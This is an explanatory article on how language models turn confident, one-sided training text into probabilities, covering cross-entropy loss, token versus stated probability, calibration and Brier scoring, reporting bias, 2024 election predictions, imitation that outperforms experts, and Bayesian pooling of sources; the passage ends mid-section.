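# How language models form probabilities from confident, one-sided text

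## What a language model's probability is and how it is scored

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a sentence, it computes a probability for every word that could come next, and it writes by sampling one word at a time from those probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People use them to draft letters and code, and increasingly to ask about the future, such as whether a central bank will cut rates or a ceasefire will hold. When asked how likely an event is, a model will give a probability, such as 70%.

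It is less clear where such a number comes from, because much of the text about unsettled events contains no numbers. For example, a columnist writes that a ceasefire will collapse, while a minister announces that it will hold. Each statement is a *one-sided source*, a text that asserts one outcome with little or no stated doubt. Researchers disagree about how a model forms a probability from such text, and about whether that probability should be treated as the *event probability*, the chance that the event happens.

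### Predicting the next word

Developers usually build a model in two stages. They first train it on an enormous body of text to predict each word from the words before it, and the product is a *base model*. *Post-training*, which is further training on instructions, human preferences or rewards, then turns the base model into an assistant. (Strictly, the unit of prediction is a *token*, which may be a word or a fragment of one. The difference rarely matters below.)

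After the words "The food was", a model might put high probability on "delicious", "expensive" and "bland", to borrow an example from Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*. Training compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next. The measure of the mismatch is the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual word:

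$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log p(w \mid s)]$$

where $s$ is the preceding text and $w$ the word that followed. With natural logarithms, a word that had probability 1 costs nothing, a word that had 0.5 costs 0.69, and a word that had 0.01 costs 4.61. Training adjusts the model to bring the average down.

Now suppose that the training text contains 100 articles on whether two governments will sign a treaty. Seventy state flatly that they will, thirty state flatly that they won't, and none mentions a chance. To keep things simple, suppose also that all the articles use the same words up to the decisive one, which is "will" or "won't". If the model gives "will" the probability $q$, its average loss at that word is

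$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q).$$

The loss is 0.693 at $q = 0.5$ and falls to its minimum, 0.611, at exactly $q = 0.7$. It then rises to 0.765 at $q = 0.9$ and 1.389 at $q = 0.99$, because each of the thirty dissenting articles has a high loss when $q$ is close to 1.

More generally, Saunshi and colleagues explain that the loss is lowest only when the model's distribution matches the true distribution of next words in the corpus, for every context that occurs there. This is because the loss equals a constant plus a measure of the distance between the two distributions, which is zero only when they are the same. They also point out that no real model reaches this minimum, because data are finite, optimisation is imperfect and the model can't represent every distribution. Training therefore pushes the model's probability towards 0.70, but a given model may well end up at a different value.

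A weaker result holds despite these imperfections. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider multiplying all of a base model's probabilities above some threshold by a common factor and rescaling the rest so that the total is still one. If the probabilities above the threshold were too high or too low as a group, some such factor would reduce the loss. Once training has settled at a minimum, no such simple change should reduce the loss further, so the model's probabilities should agree with the text *on average*, even if many are individually wrong. But the text itself can be wrong, and Kalai and colleagues note that base models may replicate the factual errors in their corpora.

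*Frequency matching* means giving each claim the probability with which it appears in the training text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, uses it as a baseline for experiments in which each mathematical problem occurs twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A frequency-matching model puts 0.5 on the correct solution. If the error can take $N$ forms, each wrong answer gets only $0.5/N$, so the correct answer is more probable than any single wrong one even though the model has no bias toward truth. The same problem could arise with the treaty articles. Suppose the thirty doubters split evenly between "the talks will collapse", "parliament will refuse" and "the deadline will pass". Each phrase gets 0.10, so signing looks seven times as likely as any of them, although the balance of the text is still 70 to 30. Comparing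 the two sides correctly requires adding up the probabilities of the different wordings first.

### Token probability and stated probability

So far "probability" has meant *token probability*, the probability a model assigns to the next piece of text. A model can also write a probability, such as "70%", when asked how likely something is. This *stated probability* is not guaranteed to equal the token probability.

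A language model gives each string of words its own probability, even when many strings mean the same thing. Asked for the capital of France, it might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) handle this by sampling many answers, grouping them by meaning and taking the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They found that base models were well calibrated by this measure on question-answering tasks. When the share was 70%, for example, the answer was right about 70% of the time.

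Grouping by meaning still leaves open what the number is a probability of. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If the model completes a sentence about how the coin landed, its token probabilities should reflect how often people write "heads", including any tendency to write it too often. If the prompt asks for a guess at the next toss, the most accurate policy is to answer "heads" every time, so the ideal token probability is 1. The right output is 60% only if the prompt asks for the chance of heads. Wagner and Abend therefore argue that token probabilities should not be used as event probabilities, and that the sound method is to have the model write the number out. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but see this as a flaw in current models that better training could fix.

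The argument about what the two numbers mean seems right, and it shows that the treaty example is incomplete. Frequency matching gives 0.70 as the token probability of "will" but no definite value for the stated probability, because none of the hundred articles contains a percentage. If a model trained on them writes "70%", something must have converted the balance of assertions into a numeral, and the loss calculation above doesn't describe that step.

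There is some direct evidence that a model's stated confidence involves more than reading off token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied trivia questions, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They copied the model's internal activity from just after an answer it had rated with low confidence to the same position after an answer it had rated with high confidence. This lowered the stated confidence, although the text of the question and answer had not changed, and copying in the other direction raised it. Activity at that position also explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. The study measured confidence in answers already given to factual questions, so the findings may or may not carry over to forecasts.

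Studies disagree on which reading is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the better one can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. For forecasts, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, took both readings from the same models on 1,613 pairings of a question from the forecasting site Metaculus with a news item. Neither reading was clearly better, and both compared poorly with the forecasts of the site's human crowd. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the token reading was an average over all the tokens of the answer, which only loosely approximates the probability of a "yes".

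### Scoring a probability

A 70% forecast about a single treaty is neither right nor wrong once the outcome is known, unlike a forecast of 0% or 100%. Scoring requires many forecasts and uses two separate criteria.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. In the statistician Philip Dawid's strict version, which Kalai and colleagues describe alongside looser ones, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster gives. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counted as half. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing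 and 1 for perfect sorting.

The usual summary of both is the *Brier score*, the mean of $(f-o)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a running test of forecasts by models and people, gives 0.25 as its reference point, the score for always answering 50%. *Expected calibration error* measures calibration alone. One groups the forecasts into bins and averages the gaps between each bin's average forecast and the share of its events that happened, weighting each gap by the bin's size.

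A small example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose ten of twenty questions resolve yes. A forecaster sorts the questions into a "likely" pile and an "unlikely" pile of ten each. Nine of the events in the "likely" pile happen, and one in the "unlikely" pile does. The forecaster has sorted the questions well, but the scores still depend on the probabilities assigned to each pile.

| Forecast for likely / unlikely pile | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score | Log loss |
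|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 90% / 10% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | infinite |

The forecaster who answers 60% and 40% for events that happen 90% and 10% of the time discriminates well, but is badly calibrated because the forecasts are much too close to 50%. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives a formula that splits the Brier score into a calibration part, here $(0.6-0.9)^2 = 0.09$, and a remainder called refinement, here $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Changing the forecasts to 90% and 10% removes the calibration part entirely, but the refinement part shrinks only if the forecaster gets better at separating events that will happen from those that won't.

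The 50% row is perfectly calibrated but useless. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out the same problem with expected calibration error. If 60% of cases are positive, answering 60% every time gets a perfect score. Lane also notes that the measured error tends to shrink as the number of forecasts grows, so figures from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare.

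The bottom row shows a pundit who never admits doubt. The pundit's Brier score of 0.10 is clearly better than the timid forecaster's. But log loss, which is cross-entropy applied to a yes-or-no outcome, becomes infinite after a single certain forecast that turns out wrong. The ranking of forecasters can therefore depend on which score is used.

Real models can also be underconfident, as in the 60/40 example. In *Depth or Description?* (2026), token probabilities pooled from four language models were excellent at separating true from false statements about animals' attributes, with an AUC of 0.962. Yet statements with a probability near 0.45 were true 78% of the time, and those with a probability near 0.75 were true 98% of the time.

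Log loss and the Brier score are both *strictly proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability (*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, 2020). A base model's training loss is a log score, so pretraining resembles a very long forecasting contest under such a rule. But the model is forecasting the next word, so its loss depends on whether the article says "will", not on whether the treaty is signed.

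### When would 0.70 be the chance of signing?

Wagner and Abend give two conditions that together ensure that the share of text asserting an outcome equals the outcome's probability when the writers have not seen the outcome. The writers' estimates must be correct, and the writers must report faithfully, in the unusual sense that they assert each outcome with a frequency equal to the probability they assign it.

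The second condition is stranger. Suppose all hundred writers correctly put the chance of signing at 70%. To produce the 70–30 split, each would have to choose at random, with a 70% chance of writing "will". Nobody writes articles like that. A writer who wants to be right picks the more likely outcome, so all hundred would predict a signing and frequency matching would give it a probability of 1.00.

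A real 70–30 split more plausibly comes from disagreement among writers. In that case, the 70% is the share of writers who think a signing is more likely than not, and it doesn't measure how likely each of them thinks it is. If seventy writers think the chance is 55% and thirty think it is 45%, their average estimate is 52%. If the seventy think 95% and the thirty 40%, the average is 78.5%. Either set of a hundred writers could publish the same hundred articles. The true chance could still be 70%, since the two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, but the split alone would give no reason to expect it.

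If each of the hundred articles instead covers a *different* treaty after the fact, and seventy report a signature, then 0.70 is the share of those treaties that were signed and a sensible first estimate for the next one. This requires signed and unsigned treaties to be equally likely to get coverage. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Treaties that are signed without fuss could go unreported in the same way.

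One treaty can't show whether the share of text works as a forecast, but a large set of events could. If it does work, about 70% of the events on which the text splits 70–30 should happen. The test has to keep the outcomes from the model. A model's *training cutoff* is the date its training text ends, and later articles can reach it only through *retrieval*, in which software fetches documents and puts them in the prompt. Karger and colleagues warn that published cutoffs are often estimates and that post-training can add later facts. If news of the outcome reaches the model through training or retrieval, which researchers call *leakage*, the score partly measures recall.

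There are three competing explanations of the probability a model gives. The first is that the model repeats the balance of what people wrote. If seventy of a hundred articles about a treaty favor one outcome, the model gives that outcome a probability near 0.70, however likely it actually is. The second is that training pools the sources, and that the pooled estimate can be better than the raw balance of the text or any one writer's opinion. The third is that the probability depends mostly on post-training and the reasoning the model produces before it answers.

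## The view that models repeat the balance of what was written

If the text on a question is slanted, even an ideal base model will have the same slant, because its training loss doesn't measure whether the text matches events. The view that models repeat the balance of the text applies to chatbots only if post-training leaves most of the slant in place.

### Three tasks with three correct answers

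Wagner and Abend make the argument most carefully. They distinguish three tasks that can all produce probabilities over the same words. In *distribution estimation*, a model learns from samples how often each output follows a given input, and the ideal result matches the process that produced the samples. In *response prediction*, the model returns a single output, and its score depends on whether that output is right. In *target distribution estimation*, the model learns about one distribution from samples of another, for example by learning how likely events are from text about them.

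Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but people write "heads" in 75% of sentences about its tosses. A model should then give "heads" a probability of 75% if its goal is to match the text, 100% if its goal is to guess the next toss, and 60% if its goal is to give the chance of heads. A model that always guesses "heads" is right 60% of the time, whereas one that guesses "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40% of the time is right $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of the time.

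The three answers can differ much more than this. Suppose that in the treaty example, where seventy of the hundred articles say "will", the true chance of a signing is 40%.

| Task | Correct output for "heads" | Correct output for "they will sign" |
|---|---|---|
| Match the text | 75% | 70% |
| Give the best single answer | 100% | 0% |
| Give the chance of the event | 60% | 40% |

Pretraining is the first task. Post-training mostly moves a model towards the second, because each answer is rewarded separately and the total reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best answer. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the pretrained model, so training stops short of that extreme. Neither stage requires a model to estimate the chance of an event, unless developers specifically reward stated probabilities.

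Studies commonly find that post-trained models give their answers token probabilities higher than their accuracy, which researchers usually call overconfidence. Wagner and Abend argue that comparing token probability with accuracy is a category error here, because a model that always gives its best guess should produce that guess more often than the guess is right.

In an example based on a 2022 survey of American adults, 80% say the Earth is round, 10% say it is flat and 10% aren't sure. A model that sampled its answers in these proportions would tell one user in ten, with full confidence, that the Earth is flat. The 10% would also be useless as an estimate of the chance that the Earth is flat, because the training text also contains the scientific evidence.

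The distinction also explains why they prefer stated probabilities. When a question asks for a probability, the accurate answer is that probability, so training a model for accuracy does not push 60% up to 100%. Ordinary post-training can reduce the remaining errors, but removing a bias towards "heads" from the token probabilities would require different text or a different loss.

But Wagner and Abend acknowledge that stating a probability requires an inference about something other than the training distribution. If a model can't make that inference, its "70%" may just be the balance of what was written, expressed as a number.

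Models can keep repeating patterns from their training text even when the prompt contradicts them. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave open models fifty prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of heads and tails. Every model favoured heads. They then added a sentence stating what percentage of the time the coin lands heads. Base models still put roughly 60–80% on heads, whatever the stated percentage. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, particularly when the figure was 0% or 100%. The models were small and the study measured token probabilities, so the result supports the view much more for base models than for a current chatbot asked for a number.

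### Reporting bias

Text can misrepresent the world even when every sentence in it is true, because people tend to leave out what is obvious and mention what is unusual. This tendency is called *reporting bias*. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found "green banana" more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in a large collection of books.

To test whether models pick this up, Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often 521 common objects appear in each of eleven colours. In the books, a colour word came directly before about 6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, compared with 20% for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. Language models' colour predictions correlated more strongly with the text than with the crowdworkers' ratings.

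The models were GPT-2 and others of its generation, but the effect also appears in later ones. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) tested four Llama and Qwen models and found that an increase of one standard deviation in the imbalance between colours in training text multiplied the odds of a colour bias by 5.7 to 9.3. But the imbalance was a poor predictor of which individual cases would show the bias, with an AUC of only about 0.6, so frequency leaves much unexplained.

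News has a reporting bias of its own. Suppose events of some kind happen with probability $p$, and that journalists report a fraction $r_1$ of the cases in which the event happens and $r_0$ of the cases in which it doesn't. With one report for each case covered, the odds in the text are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r_1}{r_0}.$$

Suppose one rumoured merger in ten goes through, and newspapers report 90% of the mergers that are completed but only 10% of those that fall through. Half of the reports then describe a completed merger, so a model that matched the reports would give the next rumoured merger a 50% chance of going through.

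Selection also affects what people write before the outcome is known. Journalists write about a merger because somebody expects it, wants it or fears it. Hardly anyone writes that two companies with no plans to merge will stay separate, just as people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of how news affects model forecasts, includes a prompt saying that most questions of this kind resolve "no" and that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. The second claim is too strong if taken literally, since companies rumoured to be in talks surely merge more often than companies picked at random. But coverage can raise the share of text saying a merger will happen by much more than it raises the chance of one.

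### Predictions about the 2024 US election

If stating a probability as a number were enough to stop a model from repeating the balance of what was written, its stated percentages should show little consistent slant. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) partly test this in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, which studies predictions of candidates' favourability, the share of people with a favourable opinion. Favourability is a fact about a population rather than the chance of an event, but polls measure it directly.

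The answers came from a dataset that Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*. They put more than 12,000 questions to twelve models almost daily from July to November 2024. Some questions asked a model to predict how voters would answer an exit poll, including whether they viewed Kamala Harris or Donald Trump favourably. Parikh and colleagues extracted the percentages and compared them with five polls, from Ipsos, ABC News/Ipsos, Quinnipiac, Gallup and CNN. The models included versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, some with internet search.

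All nine model configurations that gave usable answers about Harris overestimated her favourability, by 10–40% according to the study's summary. The median prediction was about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the average of the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well above 80%. The errors for Trump were smaller, typically 5–10%, with predictions too low compared with Quinnipiac and Gallup and too high compared with the other three polls. The predictions also varied much less between models for Trump than for Harris.

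Averaging each model's answers over seven days didn't remove the errors, and neither did internet search. Parikh and colleagues conclude that the models do not behave like "calibrated poll aggregators".

Parikh and colleagues caution that the apparent left-leaning bias may come from skewed training text rather than a political leaning in the models, which were estimating other people's opinions. Their data can't separate these two explanations. They also suggest that safety training could push models towards socially acceptable predictions, and that the training text contained much less about Harris as a candidate than about Trump.

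The study shows a large and consistent slant in the models' stated numbers, as we would expect if the view were right. But nobody measured the balance of the text about Harris in these models' training data, so the study doesn't show that the numbers match the text. The comparison is also inexact, because the models were asked about voters in an exit poll, while the benchmarks were pre-election surveys of adults, registered voters or likely voters. That difference might account for a few points of error, but hardly for predictions above 80%.

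Olmo, a model family with public training data, provides some evidence on whether such slants come from the text or from later training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model through its training stages, using 4,442 families of opinion questions. Most "deep" biases, which persist when the question changes form, were already present after pretraining, while "shallow" biases, which disappear, kept growing during post-training. So a slant that persists when the question changes form is more likely to come from the text, at least in this model. The favourability predictions came from a single question format, so it isn't clear whether they are deep or shallow.

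The same election data contain a hint that models had no single estimate of the result. Many models refused to name a winner, so Cen and colleagues inferred one by comparing a model's predictions for all voters with its predictions for each candidate's supporters. For example, if a model predicts that 90% of Harris voters, 10% of Trump voters and 50% of all voters will give a certain answer, its predictions imply an even split between the candidates. The implied winner changed with the exit-poll question. One would expect roughly this pattern if models repeated separate bodies of text on separate topics, but also if their guesses were noisy.

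In an earlier attempt, *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024) asked a model for each candidate's vote share in each state as a whole number, and used its token probabilities for the different numbers as a forecast. For 2020, whose results were in the training text, the average error was under half a percentage point. For 2024, the method gave Harris 303 electoral votes and a 95% chance of winning, but she lost. This failure is weak evidence about whether models repeat the balance of what was written, because the calculation treated the states as independent, which makes a national forecast too confident when errors run in the same direction across states. Wagner and Abend's argument also implies that the spread of a model's answers to "what percentage?" does not measure uncertainty about the vote.

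### What the view predicts

If the view is right, models should make the same mistakes as the people who wrote their training text, and they seem to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the pattern of models' forecasting errors and that of human forecasters from before ChatGPT, and attributes it to learning from "the same information ecosystem". But this is weak evidence for the view, because a surprising event would mislead any sensible forecaster, including one that weighed its sources well.

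More specifically, the view predicts that estimates should move with the *volume* of text even when the facts stay the same. If forty-one of the seventy articles predicting a signature are copies of one wire story, that side has only thirty distinct reports, the same as the other. A careful reader would discount the copies and see an even split. A frequency-matching model would still give 70%, and would go higher if more newspapers ran the story.

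The amount written about something affects at least one kind of model judgment, that of how popular it is. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in Olmo's 7.4 trillion tokens of training text. They asked two post-trained Olmo models which item in a pair was more popular, and turned the answers into a ranking. The larger model's ranking correlated at 0.80 with the number of mentions and at 0.76 with Wikipedia pageviews. Among the least-mentioned items, the correlations were 0.31 with mentions and 0.10 with pageviews.

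Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments of popularity align more closely with the training text than with Wikipedia. But all their published correlations are with the training text, and these show only that the larger model's judgments correlate with that text more strongly than Wikipedia pageviews do. Popularity is also an easy case for the view, because being written about is a large part of being popular.

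A better test is to change the text while holding the facts fixed. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) did this with settled facts, such as the capital of France, by continuing to train Qwen models on text in which some fraction of the statements were false. The models favoured the false answer 5–9% of the time when a tenth of the new text was false, 27–33% when half was, and more than 55% when at least nine-tenths was. The amount of false text therefore matters, but the models didn't simply reproduce the proportions in the new text. Even when all of it was false, they favoured the false answer at most about 64% of the time, presumably because their earlier training still had some influence.

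### The reply that text also records outcomes

The main objection to this view is that a model's corpus contains both predictions and reports of what happened afterwards, so the model could learn from the reports how far to trust the predictions.

Wagner and Abend's own framework allows for this, since they note that someone who knows how two distributions are related can learn about one from samples of the other. In the merger example, a forecaster who knows that completed mergers are nine times as likely to get a report can correct for the slant by dividing the text's odds of 1 to 1 by nine, which gives the true odds of 1 to 9.

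Next-word prediction even trains a model, to some extent, to learn the correction. A history of the treaty talks, written a year later, might quote the minister's promise that the governments will sign and then report whether they did. To predict the reported outcome well, a model has to weight ministers' promises correctly, and the balance of opinion at the time is only one of the clues. If governments signed 40% of the treaties covered by such histories, a model minimizes its loss on those passages by giving signing a 40% probability, even if writers used "will" in 70% of the articles written beforehand. The relevant text distribution depends on the context, and in some contexts it is close to the distribution of events.

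Experiments with coins show that models can do parts of this. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 further on the results of individual coin flips, one at a time, and then asked about the coins' biases. No training example stated a bias. Models trained on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time gave more probability to the answer "0.8" than models trained on a 70% coin did. This difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models correctly, although their absolute accuracy was not high. Gupta and colleagues put flip results in the prompt instead. As few as three flips moved the models' probabilities substantially towards the coin's true bias, but even a hundred did not make them match it.

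*Connecting the Dots* supplies a step missing from the treaty example by showing that a model can turn many separate statements into a stated number. But this fits the first view equally well, since a model that can turn eighty heads in a hundred flips into "0.8" might also turn seventy confident articles out of a hundred into "70%". The reply needs evidence that models treat opinions and outcomes differently, and the coin experiments contained only outcomes. Training experiments on contradictory text, such as Krestnikov's, come closer to testing this. A good forecast on a real question wouldn't settle the matter, because the model may have copied a betting market's price.

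Outcomes have a reporting bias too. Somebody always records the result of an election, so a model has many chances to learn how pre-election commentary relates to the vote. But when a rumoured merger fades away, there may never be an article saying that it failed. If models learn to correct for the balance of the text, the correction should work best for events with a scheduled, public result and worst for events that don't happen and whose failure goes unreported.

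## The view that training pools sources and can improve on them

A crowd's combined judgment is often more accurate than any one member's, and a language model learns from the writing of a very large crowd. On the second view, combining these sources makes the model's probabilities more accurate, even if every article is one-sided.

### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

The clearest demonstration comes from chess. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses its title for cases in which a model trained only to imitate a group of experts scores higher than the best of them.

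In their mathematical setting, each training example pairs a situation $x$ with the response $y$ of one expert, picked at random from $k$ experts. Every response earns a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A model with unlimited data that minimises cross-entropy loss ends up with the average of the experts' distributions:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

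Sampling from this average is the same as picking an expert at random and copying their answer. The model's expected reward is therefore the experts' average reward, which can't exceed the best expert's. So plain imitation never produces transcendence in this setting.

A lower *temperature* can produce it. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. The usual software raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the model gives its most probable answer every time, which Zhang and colleagues show is equivalent to a majority vote among the experts.

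Suppose three players each choose the right move in two of three chess positions and blunder in the other, each in a different position. Each player is right two-thirds of the time, and so is a model that samples from the average of their choices. But in every position two of the three players choose the right move, so a model at very low temperature always chooses it. If all three players made the same blunder in the same position, the low-temperature model would make it too and be no better than the players.

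To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on transcripts of chess games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and others on games by players rated up to 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict the moves as text, without being given a board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a rating of about 1500. For the 1000 model, that is about 500 points above the limit on its training games, a lead that would normally earn a player about 95% of the points in a match.

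Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This makes sense if weak players mostly make reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders. Lichess's *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* describes the same effect in another program, which it compares to "a committee of 1100-rated players".

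The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that random errors don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. This model's training games also had less varied moves in common positions than the other two sets did. Voting can't supply knowledge that all the players lack, so it can remove only the mistakes they don't share.

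### Selection and combination

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three routes to transcendence in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. One is voting, which they call *skill denoising* and which requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated. To study it, they invented facts about fictional people and places and generated text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew about 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on this text answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own.

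The right answer wins here only because the wrong ones are scattered, as in Krestnikov's baseline. A yes-or-no event has only one wrong answer, so sources that were right 20% of the time would produce a large majority for the wrong outcome. A vote on such events helps only if the sources are right more than half the time.

In *skill selection*, the model benefits because people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 50% of economic ones, and an economist is the reverse. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that gives each answer as often as it appears in the text is right $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 82\%$ of the time on either subject. Each expert alone averages 70% across the two subjects. The model doesn't need a lower temperature to outperform them, because the better source on each subject already wrote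 most of the text.

In the experiments on selection, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model still came close to perfect accuracy when enough experts mostly kept to their own subjects. News about unsettled events may well not meet that condition. For example, a columnist can write about a treaty every week because readers like the column, while the official who drafted the treaty publishes nothing about it.

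The third route, *skill generalization*, combines facts that no single source has put together. One article might report that a treaty needs a two-thirds majority in parliament, and another that 40% of members will vote against it. Together these facts imply that the treaty will fail, even though neither article predicts it. Abreu and colleagues tested a simple version with questions that required one fact from each of two experts. Their model got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which answers were common. When it wrote out the intermediate step first, it got more than 60% right. This route comes closest to what a good forecaster does, and it was the hardest for the model.

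### Why a vote is not a probability

All these experiments judged responses only as better or worse, and nobody asked the models how likely they were to be right. This matters because the operation that improves a decision can also make a probability much less accurate.

At a temperature of 0.5, a model that matches the 70–30 split of the treaty articles gives "will" a probability of

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2} = 0.84.$$

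At 0.25 the figure is 0.97, and at 0.001 it is effectively 1. The calculation uses only the 70–30 split, so the result is the same whether such majorities are usually right or wrong.

Suppose that events that 70% of sources predict happen 70% of the time. The expected Brier score is then 0.21 for a forecast of 0.70, 0.23 for 0.84 and 0.30 for certainty, so every step of sharpening makes the forecast worse. If they instead happen 90% of the time, sharpening from 0.70 to 0.84 improves the score from 0.13 to 0.09. Choosing the right temperature therefore requires a record of how often past majorities were right.

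Sharpening also acts on the token probability. When a model writes a percentage, a lower temperature makes it more likely to write the numeral it already gave the highest probability, but doesn't turn "70%" into "84%".

### How to pool confident claims

A better way to combine the articles is to treat each one as evidence. Suppose every source is right 60% of the time, whichever way the talks end, and the sources err independently. A source then says "will" with probability 0.6 if the governments are going to sign and 0.4 if they aren't. By Bayes's theorem, each "will" multiplies the odds of a signing by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and each "won't" divides them by 1.5.

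Opposing claims cancel, so only the difference between the two counts matters. If $h$ sources say "will" and $k$ say "won't", each source is right with probability $p$, and the chance of a signing before reading any of them was $r$, then

$$\text{odds of signing} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{h-k}.$$

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet found a version of this formula for juries. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, points out that Condorcet's version omitted the prior probability $r$, and derives the general form. List compares a jury that votes 12–0 to convict with one that votes 507–493. The second vote is better evidence of guilt, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. If jurors are right 60% of the time and the prior odds are even, the probability of guilt is 99.2% after the first vote and 99.7% after the second. Frequency matching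 would give 100% and 50.7%.

In the treaty example, a hundred independent articles split 70–30 have a margin of 40, which turns even odds into odds of about 11 million to one in favour of a signing. If the hundred articles come from only ten independent origins, split 7–3, the margin is 4, the odds are $1.5^4 = 5.06$ to one, and the probability is 0.84. (A temperature of 0.5 gives the same figure by coincidence.) If only 15% of comparable talks end in a treaty, the prior odds are 0.18 to one, and the same ten origins give a probability of 0.47.

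So far we have assumed that sources recognise success and failure equally well. But writers may say "will" too readily, perhaps because a breakthrough makes a better story than a stalemate. Suppose they say "will" 80% of the time when a signing is coming and 60% of the time when it isn't. If the two outcomes are equally likely, these sources are still right 60% of the time overall. But a "will" now multiplies the odds by only $0.8/0.6 = 1.33$, while a "won't" halves them. If seven of ten origins say "will" and three say "won't", the probability of a signing is 0.48, slightly below the initial 0.5.

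| Sources behind the 70% share | Prior | Chance of signing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 independent articles | 0.50 | over 0.9999999 |
| 10 independent origins | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 independent origins | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 10 origins that say "yes" too readily | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 10 origins that say "yes" too readily | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 100 independent articles that say "yes" too readily | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The share of text that says "will" is 70% in every row, so the share alone can't determine the probability. In the last row, more articles with the same split make a signing less likely, because these writers would say "will" in 80% of their text before a success and 60% before a failure, and 70% is slightly better evidence of failure. List proves a related result for jurors who recognise guilt more easily than innocence. For a fixed margin, the probability of guilt falls towards zero as the jury grows.

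The calculation also gives better sources more weight. A source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by nine, which outweighs five net votes from the 60% sources. A model could learn such weights only from text that connects claims with outcomes, such as the histories of treaty talks considered earlier.

### Sources that share their evidence

The figure of 11 million to one is suspect. If the sources' errors were independent, a 510–490 split among a thousand articles would justify 99.97% confidence, and almost every well-covered question would have a nearly certain answer in advance. Well-covered events do surprise people, so the sources must share many of their errors.

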